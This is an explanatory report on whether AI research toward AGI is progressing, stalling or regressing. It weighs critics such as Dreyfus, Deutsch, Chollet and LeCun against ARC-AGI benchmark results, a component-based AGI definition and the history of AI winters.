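# Is AI research progressing, stalled or regressing? The three positions and the evidence that separates them

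## What do progress, stall and regression mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. Some researchers think AI is advancing quickly toward AGI, some think the advance has stopped or soon will, and some think the field is moving away from it.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has always implied a view of what AI research should aim for. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI when the term came into use, calls it "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone with a narrower aim was wasting their time.

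Definitions still differ enough to outweigh other disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A casual reader might confuse that with the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work and had a median date of 2116, 69 years later.

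Most of the current dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from late 2024, is an LLM with extra training in working through intermediate steps before it answers. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers have generally made models more capable by using more of it.

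Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing the best models when they all score near the top, which is called saturation. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

### Three states, and what they are states of

Progress means a stated quantity is improving. A stall means the quantity has stopped improving even though people are still working on it (a technology that everyone has dropped is abandoned, not stalled). Regression means the quantity is getting worse, or the field is changing in ways that delay AGI.

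Nobody can check the claim that "AI is stalling" until the speaker specifies which output of AI research they mean, because there are several and they need not move together. One is capability, the range of tasks that systems can do. Another is efficiency, how much capability a given amount of compute, money or labor produces. A third is scientific understanding of why the systems work and where they fail, which people can lose as well as gain. A fourth is nearness to AGI, which most of the arguments are about but nobody can measure directly.

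Sceptics often rely on this distinction. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that running costs are falling and training compute is rising, probably faster than Moore's law (the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). It denies that the models' intelligence has kept up, and describes the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini as moderate. Those models are old now, so the post is a poor guide to the current pace, but its position is coherent because one quantity can progress quickly while another progresses slowly.

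*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from the same forum, goes further. It lists six problems that it says research must solve before AGI is possible, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, and argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. On that view, capabilities can improve every month without bringing AGI any closer. "No progress" is a strong claim, especially about reliability, but a general rise in scores doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show progress on the six problems or show that the list is wrong.

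Research productivity can fall while total output rises. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites economic research suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years across many sectors. If each researcher produces half as much but there are three times as many researchers, total output still rises by half. Whether that counts as progress or regression depends on whether one measures total output or output per researcher.

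The three states also leave out changes of pace, which is where much of the real disagreement lies. Suppose a model's score on some index starts at 100:

| State | Score in five successive years | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 100, 110, 125, 145, 170 | +10, +15, +20, +25 |
| Steady progress | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 | +10 each year |
| Slowdown | 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 | +10, +5, +2.5, +1.25 |
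| Stall | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Regression | 100, 95, 90, 85, 80 | −5 each year |

Every year in the slowdown row sets a new record, so a slowdown is a kind of progress, though headline writers would probably call it a stall. A claim of acceleration needs a unit as well as an object. A score that starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year gains 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, so its growth is accelerating in points but steady in percent.

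Opinion about AI can change a lot without becoming a claim that research has stalled or regressed. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents (programs in which an LLM carries out a task over many steps) "slop". Two months later he called them "alien tools". Wiblin, a podcast host who recounts this change, had recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later. Before he could publish it, people had started talking about acceleration instead. He finds the evidence for acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks.

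### Speed, direction and distance

Even a well-measured rate of progress isn't enough to predict when AI will reach a goal, because the remaining distance matters too. Steve Newman, a software engineer, makes this point in *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 essay in Second Thoughts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had extrapolated from the rate of improvement to predict AGI in 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay. Critics saw little advance in core intelligence since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Newman thinks both sides were arguing over a single variable, as if AI must be either moving fast toward a nearby goal or moving slowly toward a distant one. He suggests it is more like a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving fast with a long way to go.

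He thinks the ocean is wide because of how AI is tested. People evaluate AI on tasks that need little outside context and have clear right answers, because those are easy to evaluate, and they are also the easiest tasks to train a model on. In 2024, nobody published scores for running a classroom of third-graders or writing a tightly plotted novel, because it made no sense to let a model try. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to sweep the Games, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate, and can only execute plans made in advance.

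One of Newman's readers objected that several of his examples show missing access rather than missing intelligence, since a model given the email and chat history of an underperforming team would probably diagnose the trouble quite well. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it does less to weaken the underlying point that passing a list of tests doesn't show whether a model can meet requirements nobody has tested yet. Newman offers the argument as suggestive, not as proof. His list of what models couldn't attempt has become dated, but his distinction between speed and distance has not.

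Progress depends on direction as well as speed, since research can move quickly without heading toward its goal. In the talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes GPT-style models as one branch of a technology tree and leaves open how far that branch extends. If it ends short of AGI, some of the advances researchers made along it will not count as progress toward AGI.

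Any trend raises three questions: how fast the quantity is improving, whether AGI requires it, and how much progress remains. Benchmarks mostly help answer the first. The third is much harder to answer because it would take a complete list of what AGI requires, and people seem to discover those requirements as they go.

AI's capabilities and our understanding of them can both improve while the estimated distance to AGI grows. *The AI Progress Paradox*, which Newman wrote for Second Thoughts in 2023, shows a similar pattern with self-driving cars. By then, 16 years after a promising government-sponsored race, driverless cars had covered millions of miles but still weren't ready for general use. Each solved problem had let the cars travel far enough to encounter new ones, such as pranksters putting traffic cones on their hoods, or wet concrete, which one car drove into. GPT-4's success on a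 college-level biology exam had a similar effect. Most people had assumed that the exam demanded substantial reasoning, but the result persuaded Newman that shallow reasoning plus an enormous store of knowledge was enough, so AGI seemed further away than before.

Only the estimate of the remaining work grew, though, not the work itself. A later forecast is therefore not by itself evidence of regression, nor is an earlier one evidence of progress. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues cite was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey taken only one year before. The field presumably did not make 13 years of progress in one year. Respondents changed their minds about how fast research was moving, how much work remained, or both.

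### Is any progress enough?

In a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris made a well-known argument that the speed of progress hardly matters. The argument assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of possible intelligence. Harris challenged doubters to find the fault in these assumptions.

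The third assumption extends the argument from AGI to machines far beyond human ability. The first two are supposed to be enough for AGI. Brains prove that matter can be generally intelligent, so physics allows a generally intelligent machine, and continued improvement will produce one. Harris said that neither Moore's law nor exponential growth had to hold, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." He could imagine only something like nuclear war or an asteroid impact stopping improvement for good. A year earlier, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015) had made the same case about hardware, arguing that people need only continue to produce better computers.

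Even slow progress will reach a goal if the yearly gain never falls below some fixed amount. For example, if AGI is 25 units away and the gain is always at least a tenth of a unit per year, reaching it will take at most 250 years.

But the argument depends on a minimum yearly gain, which Harris's assumptions don't include. If the gains instead halve each year, from 10 units in the first year to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total after *n* years is 20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). That is 15 after two years, 18.75 after four and about 19.98 after ten. The total never reaches 20, so a goal 25 units away stays out of reach even though there is progress every year and no asteroid strikes.

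Shrinking gains do not always put a goal out of reach. Suppose each year's gain is 10 divided by the number of the year, giving 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on. These gains also shrink toward zero, but their total has no ceiling. It passes 25 in the seventh year, 50 in the 83rd and 100 in the 12,367th. The two sequences have the same first two terms, so an observer with two years of data could not tell whether a total of 25 was five years away or unreachable.

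Human brains exist, so matter in general has no ceiling below human level, but a particular method might. Harris's argument can therefore fail in a second way, if the gains are real but lead to a dead end. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking in order to play chess. As Newman recounts, programmers then built decent chess programs by methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. Those programs could keep improving at chess indefinitely without getting any closer to writing a novel.

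The best reply is that people switch methods. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose views Fisher and Severini describe at length, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but holds that new ones succeed it, each with a steeper rise than the last, so overall growth continues. He may be right, but he is assuming much more than "we just need to keep going", because a new method has to turn up whenever an old one runs out, at a price someone will pay. Innovation can stop without any catastrophe if every new idea takes more effort than the one before.

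The reply also means that the argument no longer depends on the state of current research, so it can't be used to judge that state. If AGI is certain because some method will work someday, it is just as certain when LLMs have stalled as when they are advancing quickly. This didn't matter for Harris's purpose, which was to get people to prepare early for dangerous machines, and he dismissed the appeal to distant dates as a non sequitur.

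### How the disputants divide

This report sorts positions into progress, stall and regression, but the people who hold them usually describe them in other terms. Organized debates tend to be about how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. Two examples are *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (IJCAI, 2025), a panel at an AI conference with Yoshua Bengio among the speakers, and *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (Shapira, 2025), an episode of a debate podcast.

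Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, present a model that matches the three-way scheme more closely. It compares the growth of innovations with the growth of the bottlenecks that hold innovation up. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If the two grow at the same rate, the result is a steady state. If innovations grow faster, the result is a runaway acceleration that they call the singularity world. All three outcomes describe pace, and none corresponds to regression, since even in the stagnant world new ideas only take more and more effort.

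The same paper divides the debate into two camps. Transformationalists hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and they largely assume that AGI could come soon. Skeptics doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, considers the outcome inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak one, considers it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, are willing to make long-run predictions but expect the curve to level off. Strong skeptics distrust such predictions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

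Fisher and Severini argue that the questions dividing the camps, such as whether technology grows exponentially over the long run, cannot be scientifically proven. They have a point about trends that span centuries. Whether a specific quantity rose last year is a much narrower question, and people in opposite camps can agree on the answer. In 2024, for example, Newman thought that AI was improving at an astonishing pace but that AGI was not near.

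## Does today's AI lead toward AGI at all?

Several well-known critics think AI systems can keep improving without bringing AGI any nearer. If they're right, evidence about how fast AI is improving can't show whether AGI is getting closer. They have different reasons for thinking this, and different evidence would prove each of them wrong.

### Why improvement might not count as progress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, blamed much of its optimism on the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a path that ends at the goal. Someone climbing a hill gets closer to the sky with every step but has no reason to expect to reach it. In 2012 Dreyfus went further and said there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that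 AI was possible.

No observation could refute the fallacy, because it is a point of logic that a first step doesn't guarantee a last one. For the same reason, we can't use it to determine whether a particular path is a dead end. To show that, Dreyfus needed claims about what machines can't do, and some of those have held up better than others. He was right that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, was too optimistic in 1957 when he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. But Dreyfus also seems to have doubted that cleverer search and faster machines would ever produce a champion, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mostly by searching fast.

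Dreyfus mainly criticized software that follows explicit rules. That debate was largely over by 1992, when he described his own book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, as a view of "a bygone period of history" (Dreyfus, 1992). LLMs learn from examples instead, so some of his objections don't apply to them. A machine that coped with ordinary, messy situations without anyone first listing the relevant facts would count against the rest.

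The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In the abridged version of his essay "Creative Blocks" on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he writes that AGI research "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence." Unlike Dreyfus, Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, brains included, given enough time and memory. He thinks the missing ingredient is philosophy. People can create new explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, which is how Karl Popper described science, and nobody knows how to write a program that does this. To Deutsch, making programs better at turning experience and rewards into behavior belongs to an entirely different field. In the full essay in *Aeon Magazine*, he compares expecting such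 work to produce AGI to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly.

But Deutsch's argument doesn't imply that AGI is far away. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he infers that the information for how to do it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. On his view, the field could make no progress for sixty years and then have a breakthrough the following week.

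It is hard to say what, short of AGI itself, would count against this view. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a later talk, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", which seems to rule out partial evidence in advance. But Deutsch has accepted one test. In a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to September 24, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

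No physicist has passed that test either, so failing it tells us little. The demand that the system choose its own problem is more useful, because it distinguishes Deutsch's position from a demand for harder problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. Mathematicians had posed that conjecture decades earlier, so even a correct proof would meet only part of Deutsch's standard.

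François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made a claim that is much easier to test. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguished skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and identified intelligence with the efficiency. If two programs play a card game equally well, but one needed ten million practice hands and the other needed twenty, Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent. Developers can increase a system's skill by training it on enough data, so scores can rise for years without any increase in intelligence as he defines it. An AI system that learned unfamiliar tasks from about as little experience as a person needs would be evidence against the claim that only skill has been increasing.

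Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that predicting text doesn't give LLMs a good enough model of the world to plan actions in it. He thinks researchers will need a different design that learns such models largely from video and other sensory data. If an LLM worked out how an unfamiliar environment behaved and planned successfully in it, that would be evidence against his view, and the evidence would be stronger the more the environment resembled the physical world.

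The previous section's list of unsolved problems is more piecemeal. Continual learning would come off the list if a model kept what it learned on the job, so that a correction made in January still held in March without anyone entering it again. Reliability would come off if models made no more mistakes than a competent worker over a long assignment. Data efficiency and generalization, meaning success in situations unlike those in training, overlap with Chollet's idea and with LeCun's, so a test of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar situations bears on several of these arguments.

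### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released such a test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid of each pair might contain several blue shapes, and the largest would turn red in the second. The tasks all use different rules, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the average person needs about 30 seconds per task. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

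For five years, results on the test matched his prediction. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs meanwhile grew enormously, but those without reasoning training did badly, and the latest such models still did as of March 2026. A 2024 competition raised the best score from 33 to 55.5 percent, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concluded that "New ideas are still needed to build AGI." Shortly after that competition ended, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did remarkably well on the test, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) acknowledges.

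Chollet was right that making LLMs bigger would not be enough. But the system that eventually did well on his test was still an LLM, with additional training in how to reason, so the test had shown that LLMs lacked something, not that they had to be replaced.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids but combines several rules in one task, and people take about 300 seconds instead of 30. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task, and the company Poetiq 54 percent at $30 per task by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its own solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

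ARC Prize suspects that some of this improvement came from training on ARC-like tasks. A developer can have a model invent such tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Test tasks the model has never seen will then resemble ones it was trained on. ARC Prize cites a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt didn't explain the numbering or mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score or whether anyone intended it.

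#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring secret and deliberately makes them unlike the public samples.

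The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong but representative human finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third.

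At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. An AI would get about that score by finishing only the introductory level of four of the 55 games at human efficiency. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but it could include a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. An average person would not get a perfect score.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, nearly did. Its result depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test and sets its number of attempts. In the results below, ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

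| ARC-AGI-3 result | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official launch setup | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, a very large rise. News coverage widely compared Sol's 7.8 percent with a 99.9 percent score that Astra achieved in a different setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake, which TNW had also made in its own coverage. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness understated Sol's ability, and said that two settings, one to retain reasoning and one to condense long histories, tripled its score.

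The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the one with the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. Keeping its train of thought also helps a model more than thinking longer about each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. Still, ARC Prize believes a real AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions.

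Astra's results also contradicted one of ARC Prize's predictions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected humans to keep using fewer actions than AI, because even a successful AI might have to explore much more than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan.

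This is strong evidence against the view that LLM-based systems can't learn something unfamiliar from little experience. It also counts against LeCun's position, because Astra worked out how an environment behaved and then planned in it, although a small grid with fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen. However, *ARC-AGI-3* warned that a developer could raise scores by training on many similar games, and ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had done this. The scores also measure efficiency only in actions. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt plus a small bonus for winning.

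ARC Prize concludes that Astra is a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization." It declines to call Astra AGI, and notes its statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC-AGI-3's games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

Chollet, who has also claimed that OpenAI set AGI research back, reviewed that post before publication. It differs greatly from his foundation's earlier statements. In 2024 the foundation thought the solution did not yet exist. In March 2026 it still described reasoning models as limited in unfamiliar domains, and said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. The claim about unfamiliar domains looks much weaker after Astra, but the claim about innovation still stands because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it.

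If every test that AI passes is replaced by a harder one, the skeptics might never be proved wrong. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses its tests to measure the remaining gap. It has aimed for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). That suggests the testing could stop when nobody can invent such tasks any more. But ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Most people can't do those things, so an AI that failed these tests might still be as capable as an ordinary person.

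### Scoring the distance part by part

ARC-AGI-3 tests one ability in depth, whereas Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure AI's overall distance from AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their co-authors include enthusiasts as well as skeptics such as Gary Marcus, who wrote a 2022 essay about deep learning hitting a wall. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten components taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists derived that theory from a century of data on which test scores tend to go together. Each component is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

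| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years. But three components didn't improve at all. The lowest was long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Retrieval, which includes not making things up, stayed at 4, and speed stayed at 3. If those three stayed where they were and the other seven reached perfect scores, the total would stop at 77. The three-and-a-half-year estimate therefore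 depends on progress in components that haven't improved so far.

The equal weights are also open to question. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed earns it 9 points toward AGI, but Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain new information should be called generally intelligent. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten component scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero and the measure doesn't show the improvement between them.

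Both calculations use the same ten scores, but adding them lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another, while multiplying them makes every component indispensable. Multiplying is therefore close to the skeptics' view that no gain counts as progress toward AGI until the missing piece is in place. Adding is more useful for tracking change, but a system shouldn't qualify as AGI on its total alone while one of its components is near zero.

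Another limit applies however the scores are combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, notes that this kind of definition covers many domains but doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions, the ability Chollet cares about most. GPT-5 is also more than a year old and no longer a frontier model, so the profile shows where the gaps were in 2025.

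### Could the missing parts be added?

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and published the results in a March 2025 report.

The question was about scaling, although people often cite this result as if 76 percent had called LLMs a dead end. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a large LLM with one or two new ideas added. The answers also predate most of the results above, including o3's 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so we can't infer from them what the same people would say now.

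The history of the ARC tests supports the idea that researchers can add what is missing. Critics correctly noticed that LLMs couldn't reason about new problems, and researchers remedied this by giving the same basic model more training and more time to reason. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, getting a model to write out its intermediate steps began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as part of o1. ARC Prize expects the best ideas in today's harnesses to be built into models in the same way.

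Memory is the obvious next candidate, but the evidence there is much thinner. Developers give models very long inputs and let them search stored documents, which Reynolds calls faking persistence. The harness results show how much a model gains from keeping its own reasoning within a single game. But Astra didn't have to improve from one game to the next, as an employee would with experience. It is still an open question whether storing more information can eventually substitute for learning, or whether developers will have to find a way to update the model itself as it works.

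The dispute is also partly about words. Suppose someone builds AGI in 2032 from an LLM, a new kind of memory and a component that learns from video. LeCun would be right that LLMs alone had not been enough, and his opponents would be right that LLMs had been on the path to AGI. The disagreement has practical consequences only if adding the missing component requires researchers to discard most of what they have built, because then today's investment would contribute little to AGI. Researchers added reasoning without doing so. Deutsch would presumably reply that adding creativity will require it, but he can't point to a specification of creativity that anyone could check against current systems.

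### Is AGI the right thing to measure?

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They say unfair comparisons and a bias toward human ways of thinking keep people from admitting it. In 2012, Deutsch dismissed an early form of this argument as a rationalization for the field's failure.

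People do keep raising the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that this is how the term AGI caught on, and that GPT-4.5 attracted little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Johnson reports for the University of California that judges in that test took the model for a human 73 percent of the time. But raising the standard is sometimes justified. Chess, the Turing test and ARC-AGI-1 were guesses about which tasks require general intelligence, and people learned that the guesses were wrong when narrower methods succeeded.

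Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "nonsense" to describe the models of 2025 as PhD-level intelligences, according to Futurism, because they had some abilities at that level but not in general. The most direct answer to this objection would be a model with no low scores on a profile like Hendrycks's.

A more radical response is to stop measuring progress against AGI. Dreyfus recommended something like this in 1965, at the start of his career. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* recounts his advice that nothing could be done "directly" toward machines with human-like intelligence, and that research should aim at a partnership in which computers do what they do best and people do the rest. By that measure, a model that is superb at mathematics but has no long-term memory is a success if it makes mathematicians more productive, whether or not it leads toward AGI.

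That is a sensible way to judge a tool, but many people also want to know whether machines will eventually be able to do the part of the work that the partnership reserves for humans. Answering that requires a list of the abilities people still contribute and a record of which ones AI systems are starting to acquire, but it doesn't require agreement on the word "AGI".

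## Were earlier reports of a stall right?

People have announced the end of AI progress many times. Several were right that a particular method had reached its limits, but the field as a whole kept producing results.

### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. Historians usually count two, one beginning in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s. People often cite them as times when AI stalled, but a fall in funding only shows that sponsors lost confidence, which can happen while research is still producing results.

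In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. He spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found respectable achievements in automation and brain modeling, though far fewer than researchers had promised. Robot building had gone so badly that he doubted AI was a single field.

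He complained that sponsors had spent enormous sums on machine translation and got very little for it, that speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies, and that recognizing handwriting looked "completely out of reach." He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program has more items to combine. If a program has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much work, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

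John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and didn't refer to any specific papers. Lighthill was still right about a good deal. General-purpose search had run into trouble, and he was right to distrust the scientists who wrote to him that machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s.

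He was less accurate about individual tasks. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, could recognize sentences built from about a thousand words if the speaker kept to a restricted grammar. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from ZIP codes.

Lighthill also found that programs worked when their designers built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject, the method that would succeed next. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. In the 1980s companies built an industry around this method with expert systems, programs that apply if–then rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by one estimate it saved the company $40 million in six years.

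The boom ended in the late 1980s. Expert systems couldn't learn, made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs, and became harder to maintain as the number of rules grew. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for less money.

In Britain, results mostly didn't stop before the funding did. Lighthill described work that was still succeeding, and an overview published with an online copy of his report says that British AI research continued through almost a decade of lost confidence. Expert systems are a better example of a real stall, since their limits had become obvious before most of the funding ended. But neural networks were improving in those same years, and by 1989 their progress in handwriting recognition looked like a breakthrough,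 so the stall didn't extend to all of AI research.

### Stalls hidden by published gains

A line of research can also stall while its published results keep improving. A paper that proposes a new method normally compares it with older ones, called baselines. Its authors may spend weeks tuning their own method, which means trying different settings, such as the learning rate (how much a model changes at each step of training). They have much less reason to tune the baselines, and many copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper.

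Researchers can check whether a new method caused an improvement by rerunning the old methods alongside it, on the same data and with the same tuning effort. If the gap closes, the improvement came from something else.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search by similarity. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. The paper tested 13 training methods, and tested one of them again with a technique for choosing training examples. It gave each the same network and 50 rounds of automated tuning, then averaged the results of ten training runs.

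The doubling disappeared. On a set of bird photographs, the 2006 method's top result was a matching bird 68.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than for any of its successors. The best newer methods did improve on it for cars, from 81.8 percent to 85.5, and for products, from 73.1 to 76.2, but these gains are very small for 13 years of work.

The explanation was mostly ordinary flaws in the experiments. Some earlier researchers had run the old methods with poor settings, and later papers kept citing the resulting low scores. Others had compared a new method on a strong network with old methods on a weaker one. Most papers also picked their best result by checking the test data during training, which tends to inflate scores.

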